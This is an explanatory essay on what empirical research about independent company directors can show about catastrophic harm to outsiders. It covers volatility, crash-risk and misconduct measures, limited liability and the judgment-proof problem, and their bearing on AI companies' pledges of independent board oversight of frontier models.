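# What research on independent directors can and cannot say about catastrophic risk to outsiders

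## What do independent directors oversee, and whose losses count?

An independent director is a member of a company's board who does not work for the company and has no other substantial tie to it or its managers. Since the 1990s regulators around the world have pushed companies to appoint more of them, and by 2023 nearly all of the 50 largest share markets had some minimum requirement, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*. Finance and law scholars have studied the effects of these directors, mostly by looking for benefits to shareholders. Companies that build advanced AI now promise independent oversight of dangers that would fall mainly on people who own none of their shares. Whether the older research applies to that promise depends on what boards do, whose interests they serve, and what the researchers measured.

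### What a board does

Shareholders own a large company, and managers run it day to day. The shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay, monitors performance and replaces the chief executive if the results are bad enough. The board does most of its work in committees, typically one for accounts and audits, one for executives' pay and one that picks candidates for the board.

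Responsibility for risk is split the same way. Under current New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rules, the chief executive and senior managers assess and manage the company's exposure to risk, while the audit committee discusses the policies for doing so. Under the NYSE manual, the committee should discuss the company's "major financial risk exposures" in particular. The manual also advises the committee that sets the chief executive's long-term pay to consider how the company's shares have performed relative to others.

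Managers spend shareholders' money and know much more about the business than shareholders do. They may prefer a larger company or an easier job to higher returns for shareholders, who may not find out. Economists call this the agency problem.

Reformers put their hopes in outside directors because a board made up of the chief executive's subordinates is poorly placed to oversee the chief executive. Independent directors do not need the chief executive's goodwill to keep a salary, and a good reputation can bring them seats on other boards. Guo and Masulis (2019), in *Board Structure and Monitoring*, set out these arguments and the reasons for doubt. Outsiders see less of what happens inside the company and cannot easily check what managers tell them. They usually own few shares, so they gain little from careful work, and the more of them there are, the easier it is for each to leave the work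 to the others. Guo and Masulis conclude that theory alone cannot settle whether adding independent directors improves oversight of the chief executive.

A model by the economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, on which Guo and Masulis draw, makes the case for optimism more exact. The board does not know how able its chief executive is. It learns something from the company's results and can learn more by investigating. A replacement's ability is also uncertain, but that uncertainty has value because the board can dismiss a replacement who turns out badly and keep one who turns out well. The model assumes that independent directors are more willing to investigate, so they get more use out of the right to dismiss and tolerate poor results for less time. In this model, poor company performance prompts the board to act. A chief executive who runs a profitable and dangerous plant therefore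 gives the board no reason to look closer until the danger affects the accounts.

### Who counts as independent

Under NYSE rules, a director is independent only if the board determines that they have no material relationship with the company. The rules also disqualify some directors whatever the board decides. A director is not independent if, in the last three years, they have worked for the company, a close relative has been one of its executive officers, or they have received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it within any twelve months, not counting directors' fees and pensions. Various ties to the company's auditor also disqualify a director, as does a current job at a business whose trade with the company exceeds $1 million or 2 per cent of that business's revenue, whichever is more.

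Owning a large number of shares does not by itself disqualify someone as an independent director because, in the manual's words, "the concern is independence from management". An investor with a fifth of the stock can qualify, which makes sense for the agency problem, since such a person has a strong motive to watch the managers. But independent directors need not be independent of shareholders. A director may pass every test and still favour a gamble that enriches the owners and endangers people nearby.

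### What the exchanges required in 2003

Most of the better evidence about independent directors in the United States goes back to one change in stock exchange listing rules. In February 2002, after several prominent companies had failed, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, asked the exchanges to review their standards for listed companies. After scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, the NYSE and Nasdaq filed their proposals on independent directors that August and October. The SEC approved them on 4 November 2003 (Federal Register 2003).

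The new rules required every listed company to have a majority of independent directors. They also tightened the definition of independence and took three tasks away from managers. At NYSE companies, committees made up only of independent directors had to nominate new directors, set the chief executive's pay and oversee the audit. Nasdaq let the independent directors handle pay and nominations as a group if a company had no committee for them. Directors also had to meet regularly without managers present. Most companies had until their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004, or 31 October 2004 if that came sooner. Companies that elect only part of the board each year could have until the end of 2005. Both exchanges still require an independent majority, according to the law firm Sidley.

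A company listed on the NYSE does not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations, if a person, a group or another company holds more than half of the votes. This exemption matters for companies with a dominant founder. One investor who wrote to the SEC objected that it would also excuse companies with two classes of shares, where people with a minority of the equity hold a majority of the votes. The exemption remains in the NYSE manual.

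The exchanges justified these rules by their benefits to investors. The NYSE wanted to reduce lax and unethical behaviour by making it easier for shareholders to monitor companies and directors, and Nasdaq wanted to raise investors' confidence in the companies it listed. In the press release of the SEC (2003), William Donaldson, then the SEC's chairman, also predicted benefits for investors. One NYSE provision went slightly beyond investors by requiring companies to disclose a way for "interested parties" to contact the non-management directors. One commenter on the draft asked the SEC who these parties were, and another wanted to limit the provision to employees.

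### How a change of rules becomes evidence

Guo and Masulis explain why it is misleading simply to compare companies that have independent boards with those that do not. Independent directors who care about their reputations may prefer to join boards that already monitor managers closely. Independent boards and strict oversight would then go together in the data even if independence had no effect.

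A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a change, such as a new rule, that affects some companies and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. The 2003 rules come close, because many companies already had a majority of independent directors while others had to change their boards. Researchers can then subtract the change in one group's outcomes from the change in the other's, a method called difference-in-differences.

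Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does. Say that before the rules, companies without an independent majority dismissed 10 per cent of their chief executives after a bad year, and companies with one dismissed 14 per cent. After the rules the figures are 16 and 17 per cent. Comparing the two groups beforehand suggests that independence adds 4 points. Comparing the affected companies with their own past suggests 6. But the unaffected companies also became stricter, by 3 points, perhaps because the scandals had frightened every board in the country, and that part of the rise has nothing to do with the rule:

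$$\text{effect} = (16 - 10) - (17 - 14) = 3 \text{ points}$$

This comparison assumes that, without the rule, both groups of companies would have changed in the same way, which nobody can observe directly. The companies that lacked an independent majority in 2002 had chosen their boards, and if they would also have reacted differently to the scandals, the estimate is wrong. Guo and Masulis reduce this risk by pairing affected companies with unaffected ones from the same industry that had, based on their observable features, a similar likelihood of falling short of the rules. They also point out that some companies had an independent majority but a nominating committee that was not fully independent, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the board and the committee. They measure how strongly the forced departure of a chief executive depends on poor company performance, and report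 that this dependence grew at companies that had to change.

Even if the assumption held perfectly, the estimate would describe companies that a rule forced to adopt independent oversight, and it might not apply to companies that adopt it voluntarily.

### Harm outside the company, and four meanings of risk

External harm is loss that falls on people who neither own a company nor are compensated by it. For example, a varnish factory that lets solvent drain into the ground saves money but contaminates its neighbours' wells. The neighbours' loss is external because they own no shares in the factory and receive nothing from it. If a court makes the factory compensate them in full, the owners bear the loss and it is no longer external.

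People who ask how risky the factory is may mean different things. One investor may mean stock volatility, which is how much the returns on its shares vary, usually measured as their standard deviation over a year. A rise in the price of resin can increase volatility, and so can an unexpectedly good summer, because standard deviation counts unexpected gains as well as losses. Another investor may care only about crash risk, which is how prone the shares are to sudden large falls compared with the rest of the market. The factory would have a high crash risk if its managers hid three years of losses and then had to disclose them all at once.

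A lawyer is more likely to mean a breach of law. Board researchers use "corporate misconduct" mainly for accounting fraud, breaches of regulation, conduct that leads to lawsuits, and anti-competitive acts. This only partly overlaps with harm to outsiders. False accounts can ruin shareholders without polluting anyone's water, and where rules are weak, a factory may poison nearby wells legally.

If the factory also keeps a large tank of toxic gas, the neighbours have a fourth concern. The tank is very unlikely to burst in any given year, but if it did, it might kill hundreds of people, and the damage would exceed everything the company owns. Catastrophic risk is a small chance of harm that falls mostly on outsiders and is too large for the company to pay for. The company's share price can stay steady and its legal record clean for decades while the tank corrodes.

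### Whether a measure fits, and whether a result travels

A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is said to measure. Suppose a researcher wants to know which factories endanger their neighbours, and ranks them by the volatility of their shares because share prices are free and complete. The ranking could be worthless even if the arithmetic were correct, because volatility doesn't measure danger to neighbours. Counts of independent directors raise the same question of validity. Guo and Masulis mention that a nominee can meet the official definition of independence and still have social connections to the chief executive, so a count may overstate how many directors are independent in practice.

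External validity is whether a result holds for organisations and outcomes other than those studied. The findings of a careful study of American listed companies in 2004 may be correct for those companies but wrong for a private company, a company that one person controls, or a company with an unfamiliar product.

On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the finance scholars Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang describe using the 2003 rules to study injuries and illnesses among employees. Their study measures harm to people other than shareholders directly, without using share prices as a proxy. But this kind of harm is common. American private employers had about 4.9 million non-fatal injuries a year from 1996 to 2008, the period studied, so a change in the rate can show up within a few years. Counting injuries does not show whether a board that reduces them also reduces the chance of a disaster that has never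 happened.

Both kinds of validity came to matter for AI on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord that day, under which each company is to have an independent board committee oversee the controls on its frontier (most capable) models. Evidence from ordinary companies can tell us whether such committees will prevent a catastrophe only if the outcomes in the studies stand for rare and enormous harm to outsiders, and the results hold at companies quite unlike the ones that had to change their boards in 2004.

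## Which risks does board research measure, and what has it found?

Most studies of independent directors measure outcomes using share prices, company accounts, or the files of regulators and courts. These records cover thousands of companies over many years. Companies and exchanges produce prices and accounts for investors, so these records reflect harm to anyone else only if it eventually costs the company money. The files of regulators and courts include other harm to outsiders, but only what someone noticed and pursued.

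### Swings in returns and profits

Stock volatility is the standard deviation of a share's returns. For returns $r_t$ on $n$ days, weeks or months, with average $\bar r$, the formula is:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(r_t-\bar r)^2}$$

Shareholders take both the gains and the losses when a company's share price moves. Researchers often separate movements that follow the whole market from those specific to the company, which they call firm-specific or idiosyncratic risk.

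The same formula can be applied to return on assets, which is a year's profit divided by the value of everything the company owns. A varnish factory with assets of $200 million and a profit of $10 million has a return of 5 per cent. If it earns 5, 6 and 4 per cent in three successive years, the standard deviation is 1 percentage point. A rival that earns 5, 12 and minus 2 per cent has the same average but a standard deviation of 7 points. Managers have some discretion over when a cost appears in the accounts, so steady returns may partly reflect bookkeeping.

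Two studies used the 2003 listing rules to ask whether independent directors reduce these swings. *How do Independent Directors Influence Corporate Risk‐Taking?* (Jiraporn and Lee, 2018) compared companies that had to add independent directors with companies that already had enough. Jiraporn and Lee attribute the requirement to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although it came from the exchanges. Using the volatility of daily returns to measure risk, they estimate that independence cut total risk by 24.87 per cent and firm-specific risk by 12.60 per cent.

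Bird, Huang and Lu (2018), in *Board independence and the variability of firm performance*, applied difference-in-differences to a wider set of outcomes. Variability fell more at companies that had lacked an independent majority, in monthly share returns, return on assets, capital spending, cash holdings and the frequency of takeovers, among other outcomes. They conclude that independent directors weaken the chief executive's hold on the board, which makes the company's decisions less extreme. Agreement across so many outcomes makes a chance result less likely, but they are not separate tests, because a company that buys fewer rivals will usually have steadier spending and profits too.

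In Jiraporn and Lee's estimates, total risk fell about twice as much as firm-specific risk, which implies that the part of a share's movement that follows the market fell even more. Directors could have caused this by turning down projects that do well only in a boom. But American share prices were also much calmer in 2004 than in 2002. If the affected companies were already more sensitive to the market, their volatility would have dropped further than other companies' whatever their directors did, and the estimates would include that difference in the effect of independence.

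In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, Jiraporn and Lee write that a board should ensure that managers take the amount of risk that is best for shareholders, which may not be the lowest amount. Managers may take too little risk because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, or too much because their pay rises with results. Jiraporn and Lee interpret the fall in volatility as a sign that managers had been taking too much.

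In a later study of a different risk, they and two co-authors estimate that an independent majority raises customer concentration, the extent to which a company depends on a few customers, by between 12.98 and 32.43 per cent (Chatjuthamard, Kijkasiwat and colleagues, 2023). A company with few large customers suffers more when one leaves. The researchers argue that managers avoid this risk more than shareholders would like, and that independent directors correct this.

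Both results are consistent with boards serving their shareholders. But because this theory fits a fall and a rise in risk equally well, it cannot predict which one the next company will see. It also does not show that the amount of risk shareholders prefer is acceptable to the people who live next to the plant.

In China, the effect on the volatility of share returns was the opposite. Zhang, Cheong and Rasiah (2018), in *Board independence, state ownership and stock return volatility*, found that enforcing board independence during the reform of state enterprises significantly increased volatility. They used panel models to follow companies over time and did not compare companies affected by a rule with unaffected ones, so some of the disagreement with the American studies may come from the method. Ownership may matter too. A manager who answers to a government may run a company more cautiously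 than private investors would want, and independent directors who pressed for higher returns would then raise its volatility. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a reform that lowered the volatility of American shares raised it in China.

### How researchers measure crashes

Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou (2022), in *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk*, set out the usual steps for measuring crash risk. The researcher starts with a year of weekly returns and removes whatever the rest of the market can account for, using a regression:

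$$r_w = \alpha + \sum_{i=-2}^{2}\beta_i\, r^{\text{market}}_{w+i} + \sum_{i=-2}^{2}\gamma_i\, r^{\text{industry}}_{w+i} + \varepsilon_w$$

Here $r_w$ is the company's return in week $w$, and the sums cover the returns of the market and of the industry in that week, the two weeks before and the two weeks after. The leftover $\varepsilon_w$ is the part of the return specific to the company, and the researcher works with its logarithm, $R_w = \ln(1+\varepsilon_w)$. Because $\varepsilon_w$ leaves out movements shared with the market and the industry, a panic that sinks every bank's shares in the same week mostly drops out of each bank's crash risk.

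The simplest measure is whether a company has a crash in a given year, defined as at least one week in which $R_w$ falls more than 3.09 standard deviations below its average. If returns followed a normal distribution, a fall this large would occur in one week out of a thousand, and about 5 per cent of companies would crash in any year.

The two measures that board researchers use most often are continuous. NCSKEW, short for "negative coefficient of skewness", is

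$$\text{NCSKEW} = -\,\frac{n(n-1)^{3/2}\sum R_w^3}{(n-1)(n-2)\left(\sum R_w^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of weeks and each $R_w$ is measured from the average. Cubing keeps the sign of a return and gives large ones far more weight than small ones, so one very bad week can dominate the sum. The minus sign in front turns a lopsided run of losses into a high score.

DUVOL, for "down-to-up volatility", compares the weeks below the average with the weeks above it:

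$$\text{DUVOL} = \ln\!\left\{\frac{(n_u-1)\sum_{\text{down}}R_w^2}{(n_d-1)\sum_{\text{up}}R_w^2}\right\}$$

Here $n_u$ and $n_d$ are the numbers of up and down weeks. A high value means the share price moves more sharply when it falls than when it rises.

Suppose that over ten weeks company A has eight weeks of plus 1 per cent, one of minus 2 and one of minus 6, with the market's influence already removed. The returns add up to zero. Their squares add up to 48 and their cubes to minus 216, so

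$$\text{NCSKEW}_A = \frac{10\times 27\times 216}{9\times 8\times 48^{3/2}} \approx 2.44, \qquad \text{DUVOL}_A=\ln\frac{7\times 40}{1\times 8}=\ln 35\approx 3.56$$

Company B has the same returns with every sign reversed, and company C has A's returns divided by ten.

| Invented company | Eight weeks | Ninth week | Tenth week | Standard deviation | NCSKEW | DUVOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1% each | −2% | −6% | 2.31% | 2.44 | 3.56 |
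| B | −1% each | +2% | +6% | 2.31% | −2.44 | −3.56 |
| C | +0.1% each | −0.2% | −0.6% | 0.23% | 2.44 | 3.56 |

A and B are equally volatile, although one had a bad surprise and the other a good one, and only the crash measures distinguish them. A and C have identical crash risk on NCSKEW and DUVOL, although C's worst week cost its shareholders a tenth as much, because these measures depend on the shape of the returns and not their size. The yes-or-no measure also compares each fall with the share's own usual movements. A's worst week would not count as a crash, because the threshold for a share this volatile is a fall of 7.1 per cent.

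These measures come from *Forecasting Crashes* (Chen, Hong and Stein, 1999), which applied them to daily returns over six-month periods on two American exchanges. (The paper describes DUVOL as a ratio of standard deviations, but its formula omits the square root, giving a ratio of variances. This doubles every value but doesn't change how companies rank.) In the paper's data, NCSKEW and DUVOL have a correlation of 0.88 with each other and almost none with volatility.

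They also found that neither measure persists. The correlation between a company's NCSKEW in one half-year and the next was about 0.05, against 0.72 for volatility. A corroding tank stays dangerous from one half-year to the next, so a measure that barely correlates between half-years is poorly suited to measuring that kind of danger.

### Hidden bad news

Chen and colleagues built the measures to test a theory about disagreement among investors, in which company managers play no part. Many investment funds are not allowed to bet against a share, so when their managers think it overpriced they stay out of the market, and the price does not reflect what they know. If the optimists later become less optimistic, the price has to fall until the pessimists will buy, and the pessimists' bad news comes out as it falls. The theory implies that a share becomes more prone to crash after heavy trading,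 a sign of disagreement, and Chen and colleagues found this.

Most later researchers explain crashes by what managers do. In the account that Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou summarise, managers protect their pay and careers by concealing bad news, which they can do by adjusting the accounts or keeping unprofitable projects going. When there is more bad news than they can hide, it all comes out at once and the share price collapses. Directors who watch managers closely should prevent the build-up, so board researchers have a reason to study crashes. The three researchers found that about 90 per cent of 94 papers on crash risk published in prestigious journals since 2009 relied on some version of the agency problem.

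Chen and colleagues had also considered managers who withhold bad news, but reached the opposite conclusion. They suggested that such managers release good news at once and bad news slowly, so the share price would rise suddenly and fall gradually. Concealment can therefore raise or lower NCSKEW, depending on whether the bad news comes out all at once or gradually.

The evidence for the hidden-news explanation has weakened. Hutton, Marcus and Tehranian (2008), in *Opaque Financial Reports, R-Square, and Crash Risk*, found that companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation were more likely to have stock price crashes, but that the link seemed to fade after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Andreou and colleagues, using data from 1974 to 2019, found no significant link between opaque accounts and a crash in the following year. Spending on unprofitable projects predicted crashes over the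 full period, though only weakly in some tests, and did not predict them after 2003.

They also found that crashes have become much more common. In 1950, 5.5 per cent of listed American companies had a crash, close to what the normal distribution implies. In 2019, 23 per cent did, as did 27 per cent of the companies in a database of executives' pay. Over the last ten years of that period, opacity and wasteful investment both declined. Managers may have found ways of hiding bad news that the usual test for manipulated accounts does not detect. Whatever the cause, it is hard to argue that a high crash score is a sign of a deceitful manager.

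Even if the hidden-news explanation were right, crash risk would measure disclosure as much as danger. Suppose two companies each own a factory with equally corroded tanks of toxic gas. One reports the corrosion after each inspection, and its share price slips a little each quarter. The other says nothing until a journalist obtains the inspection reports, and its share price collapses in a week. The neighbours of both factories are in the same danger, but only the second company gets a high crash score. If its directors had forced managers to publish the reports early, they would have lowered the score without repairing anything. Early disclosure might help the neighbours, who could read the reports and complain, but the score would improve whether or not they did.

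### Boards and crash risk

Hu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate board reforms around the world and stock price crash risk*, studied companies in 41 economies that passed major board reforms between 1990 and 2012. The risk of a stock price crash fell by about 13 per cent after the reforms. It fell more at companies where agency problems had been worse, and the researchers attribute the effect to more transparent accounts and more efficient investment. Because the evidence covers so many countries, it does not depend on the particular conditions of American markets after Enron. But such reforms usually include audit committees and a separate chair as well as independent directors, so the 13 per cent fall cannot be attributed to independence alone.

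Lawrence, Nguyen and Wick (2025), in *Stock crash risk and the independent board leadership structure*, found that crash risk is significantly lower at companies where an independent director chairs the board, especially companies that need close monitoring. Companies with an independent chair also put more financial experts on their audit committees, correct their published accounts less often, release fewer unexpectedly bad results and are more likely to replace the chief executive after a crash. These findings could mean that boards with an independent chair get bad news out early, or that companies choose independent chairs because they are already careful.

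*The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* (2025) links friendly boards to higher crash risk and suggests groupthink as a reason.

The evidence on directors' pay conflicts. Tan's *Skin in the Game* reports on a study he and three colleagues did of American companies from 2008 to 2021. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of outside directors' pay that came in shares and options was associated with 26 to 28 per cent lower crash risk, as measured by NCSKEW and DUVOL. These measures describe the shape of returns, so the result does not mean that there were a quarter fewer crashes. To get closer to cause and effect, the team used a 2012 Delaware court ruling that required companies to show that directors' pay was fair to shareholders. Companies incorporated in Delaware then paid directors more in equity, and their crash risk fell further than that of other companies. However,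 the ruling might also have made Delaware directors more careful in general, which would lower crash risk regardless of equity pay.

Andreou, Antoniou and colleagues (2016) found in *Corporate Governance and Firm-specific Stock Price Crashes* that crash risk rises with the proportion of outside directors who hold shares in the company. The two studies measure different things, since a director can hold many shares and receive few as pay, but they hardly support a single view of how ownership affects a director's judgement.

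The 2016 study also compared 21 features of governance at once, grouped under ownership, accounting, board structure and managers' incentives. Few other studies compare so many. Together the features explained between 13.1 and 23.0 per cent of one standard deviation of crash risk. Ownership alone explained about 9 per cent and accounting 3.4 per cent, while board structure added very little on its own.

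### Company value and the price of independence

Tobin's Q is the market value of a company divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. Researchers usually approximate it from share prices and accounts:

$$Q \approx \frac{\text{market value of shares}+\text{debts}}{\text{book value of assets}}$$

If the varnish factory has assets of $200 million, debts of $60 million and shares worth $240 million, its Q is 1.5. Investors value the business at 50% more than its assets, perhaps because they expect it to be well run. A fall in Q is a loss to shareholders. But Q rises if the factory saves money by letting solvent drain into the ground and investors do not expect it to have to pay for the damage.

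*Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015) found that company value rose after board reforms in 41 countries, and linked the rise to independent directors, audit committees and the separation of chair and chief executive. The gains came mainly in countries with weak legal institutions, and mainly from "comply or explain" reforms, which let a company depart from a rule if it explains why. A Swedish study, *The effects of board independence on busy directors and firm value*, found that Tobin's Q fell at companies required to have an independent majority. The author attributes the fall more to the majority requirement than to hiring individual independent directors.

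A company can also lose knowledge when its board becomes majority independent. In *Revisiting board independence mandates*, Bowen and Taillard (2025) compare two ways American companies complied with the new listing rules. Some had to replace insiders with newcomers. Others reclassified existing directors, such as long-departed employees, who met the new definition of independence. The route available to a company depended largely on the histories of directors it had appointed before the rules existed, which makes the comparison closer to a natural experiment.

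Return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at companies that had to replace directors, relative to those that could reclassify them. At a company with assets of $1 billion, that is $27 million a year. The two groups had followed similar paths before 2002. Afterwards, the companies that replaced directors had higher overheads and lower labour productivity. Bowen and Taillard conclude that former employees on the board had contributed knowledge of how the business worked.

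This result affects how to read other studies of the 2003 rules. Some companies became formally more independent by reclassifying directors they already had. A study that groups them with companies that appointed new directors averages the effects of two different changes. If volatility fell mostly at companies that replaced directors, the true effect of new directors is larger than the estimates suggest. If it fell just as much at companies that only reclassified them, something other than independence contributed to the fall.

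The loss of 2.7 points falls on shareholders, who might accept it in return for stricter oversight. It may matter to outsiders because a former plant manager on the board, though less independent than a retired banker, knows what a failing valve looks like. Bowen and Taillard did not test whether boards that lost such people became worse at noticing physical danger.

### Misconduct on the record

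Measures of misconduct come closest to capturing harm outside the company, because laws protect workers, customers and neighbours as well as investors. Researchers count three main kinds of event.

A restatement is a company's correction of its published accounts. It can correct an honest mistake, so some researchers, including Tan and his colleagues, count only restatements that a database flags as fraudulent. People who bought shares at prices based on false figures bear the loss. An enforcement action is a penalty or settlement obtained by a regulator or prosecutor. Lawsuits come from private parties, often shareholders who sue as a group. A high value on any of these measures means that a company was caught often or paid a lot.

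*Board Independence and Corporate Misconduct* (Neville, Byron and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this research. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies to estimate an average relationship, and it covers 135 studies from more than 20 countries. According to White's *Study*, a Lehigh University article about the research, the team counted acts that deceive or swindle investors or other important stakeholders, including some legal acts that people consider wrong.

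Neville and colleagues found that companies with more independent boards generally had less misconduct. The relationship was strongest for independent audit committees. It was weaker in countries with more corruption, but even there companies with independent audit committees had less misconduct. One of the four researchers, writing for Lehigh College of Business, says the link with misconduct is about twice as strong as the link others have found between independence and company performance.

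Pooling 135 studies reduces noise but does not remove a bias they share, such as the tendency of careful companies to attract independent directors. The result for audit committees is the most convincing because these committees read the accounts and so can clearly catch fraud there. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about hazards that never appear in the accounts.

Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski (2022), in *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct*, used a much broader record, Violation Tracker, a database of penalties that the non-profit Good Jobs First compiles. They matched it with data on the boards of 2,844 listed American companies outside finance. Most of the violations in their sample concerned safety, employment or the environment. In this sample, companies with a larger share of independent directors had more violations. Companies with well-functioning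 audit committees had fewer, as in the meta-analysis.

A board with more independent directors might be worse at preventing violations, perhaps because its members know less about the business. Or companies already in trouble might appoint more of them. Independent directors might also make it easier for violations to come to light. Suppose a company commits ten violations a year and regulators find 30 per cent, or three. New directors cut the violations to eight but insist on reporting problems, so regulators now find half. Recorded violations rise from three to four even though the company's conduct has improved. Eugster and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see undetected violations, or violations that a company caught and stopped itself. They expect undetected violations to be a small problem because listed companies attract so much scrutiny, which is more plausible for price-fixing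 than for a slow leak into groundwater.

A single total can also hide opposite patterns in different types of violation. In the same data, companies with more women on the board had fewer environmental, safety and financial violations, but more violations of employment, government and health-related laws. If the effect of independence also varies by type of violation, the overall result may not describe any one type.

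The researchers count violations and add up the penalties. They describe the total penalties as the direct damage to shareholders, because penalties come out of the company's income. If the factory poisons a well and pays a $50,000 fine, the study records $50,000, regardless of the harm to the people who drank the water. A few studies measure injuries or pollution directly, which requires a different kind of data.

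### Whose losses the measures record

Few of these measures would reflect harm to outsiders unless it also hurt the company, and a disaster that has not yet happened has little effect on any of them.

| Measure | Loss it records | Who bears that loss | Would harm to outsiders show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of share returns | Unexpected falls in the share price, together with unexpected gains | Shareholders | Only if investors learn of the harm and expect the company to pay for it |
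| Variability of return on assets | Swings in yearly profit | Shareholders, and lenders if the losses are deep | Only once the company pays fines, compensation or clean-up costs |
| Crash risk (yes-or-no measure, NCSKEW, DUVOL) | Sudden falls relative to the share's usual movements, after removing those of the market and industry | Whoever holds the shares at the time | Only if the news arrives suddenly and is costly to the company; gradual disclosure hides it |
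| Tobin's Q | Lower market value relative to assets | Shareholders | Harm that the company does not pay for can raise the score |
| Level of return on assets | Lower profit | Shareholders | Harm that saves the company money can raise the score |
| Restatements | Errors or fraud in published accounts | Investors who bought at the wrong price | Almost never |
| Enforcement actions | Violations that authorities found and punished, or the size of the penalties | Shareholders pay the penalty; workers, customers or neighbours may have suffered the violation | Partly: only illegal harm that someone detected, and often only at the value of the fine |
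| Lawsuits | Claims against the company | The claimants until the company pays, then shareholders | Partly: only if the victims can identify the cause and afford to sue |

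## Why can a company be safe for its shareholders and dangerous for everyone else?

A company that harms outsiders cannot pay them more than it owns. Its shareholders therefore lose the same amount whether the damage equals the value of the company's assets or is a hundred times greater.

### Limited liability and the care a company takes

Shareholders do not owe a company's debts, so the most they can lose is the value of their shares. Lawyers call this limited liability. If the varnish factory's tank bursts and a court awards the neighbours $1.2 billion, the neighbours can claim what the factory owns, but not the shareholders' homes or savings. The rule lets people buy small stakes in many companies without worrying that any one company will ruin them, which makes it easier for companies to raise money.

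A person or company is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay everything a court orders them to pay, which can leave victims with nobody to collect from. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as if it could cost only $30,000. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

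In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much care to take, at a cost $x$. The chance of an accident, $p(x)$, falls as the company takes more care, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm $H$, and the company is worth $W$, which is less than $H$. The total cost to everyone is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

$$x + p(x)H$$

If the company must pay for any accident it causes, and cares only about its average costs, it minimises a smaller sum:

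$$x + p(x)W$$

Society would benefit from more spending on precautions until the last dollar prevented only one dollar of expected harm. The company stops when the last dollar saves it only one dollar in expected losses, although that dollar still prevents $H/W$ dollars of expected harm overall, where $H$ is the harm and $W$ is the company's worth. If the harm is a hundred times the company's worth, the company will turn down a precaution that prevents $90 of expected harm for every dollar it costs.

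Under strict liability, a company must pay for any accident it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers proper, which can give it a stronger incentive to take care. Suppose the tank has a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting each year, with harm of $1.2 billion, and the factory's shares are worth $240 million. An inspection programme costs $200,000 a year and halves the chance, which prevents $600,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the programme saves the shareholders only $120,000, so they would reject it. Under negligence, if the court regards the programme as proper care, it removes their whole expected loss of $240,000, so they would pay for it.

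Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has little reason to ask whether it should keep a tank of toxic gas near houses at all.

### A company worth $100 billion

If $p$ is the yearly chance of a disaster, the expected losses are

$$\text{shareholders: } p\times\min(H,W) \qquad\qquad \text{society: } p\times H$$

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected annual loss is $100 million for its shareholders and $10 billion for society as a whole.

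A precaution that costs $1 billion a year would halve the chance of a catastrophe. It would reduce expected losses by $50 million a year for the shareholders and $5 billion a year for society. A board that acted only for the shareholders would reject it, because it would cost them twenty times what it saved. A negligence rule would not change the decision, because even if taking the precaution removed all liability, the shareholders would save only $100 million a year.

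Shareholders have even less reason to limit the damage. An emergency plan that cut the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, without making the disaster any less likely, would be worth $9 billion a year to society but nothing to shareholders, who would lose all $100 billion either way.

These numbers are invented, and comparing expected losses probably understates the conflict. That comparison treats a small chance of losing $10 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion, but most people would pay extra to avoid the chance of ruin.

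If the board bought the $1 billion precaution anyway, the company's return on assets would fall, and a researcher who saw only the lower return might conclude that the board was failing.

### Why the usual remedies run out

Compulsory insurance can correct the owners' incentives in principle. An insurer that covered the full $10 trillion would charge at least $10 billion a year. If the insurer could verify the precaution, it would cut the premium by $5 billion, and the company would spend $1 billion to get the reduction. But if the insurer could not observe the company's level of care, Shavell's model implies that a fully insured company would take none. An insurer without $10 trillion would also be judgment proof.

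Companies will not voluntarily buy enough insurance, because much of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never have borne. In Shavell's small example, that share is 70 per cent. For the company worth $100 billion, it is 99 per cent.

A government could instead restrict a dangerous activity to companies with enough assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out companies whose activities are worthwhile. A chemical plant might be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not for its worst accident. If the worst accident would cost $10 trillion, requiring enough assets to cover it would shut out practically every company.

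Neither safety regulation nor the threat of prison for managers depends on what a company can pay. But regulators have to know which precautions to demand. Armour and Gordon (2014), in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, add that companies pursuing a higher share price have a reason to lobby for weaker rules, because lobbying may cost less than complying. A board that serves its shareholders well might approve the lobbying.

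### Why better oversight can mean more risk

Whether a board that represents the shareholders makes a company safer depends on what the managers would have done without it. They might have been careless, or they might have been more cautious than the shareholders wanted.

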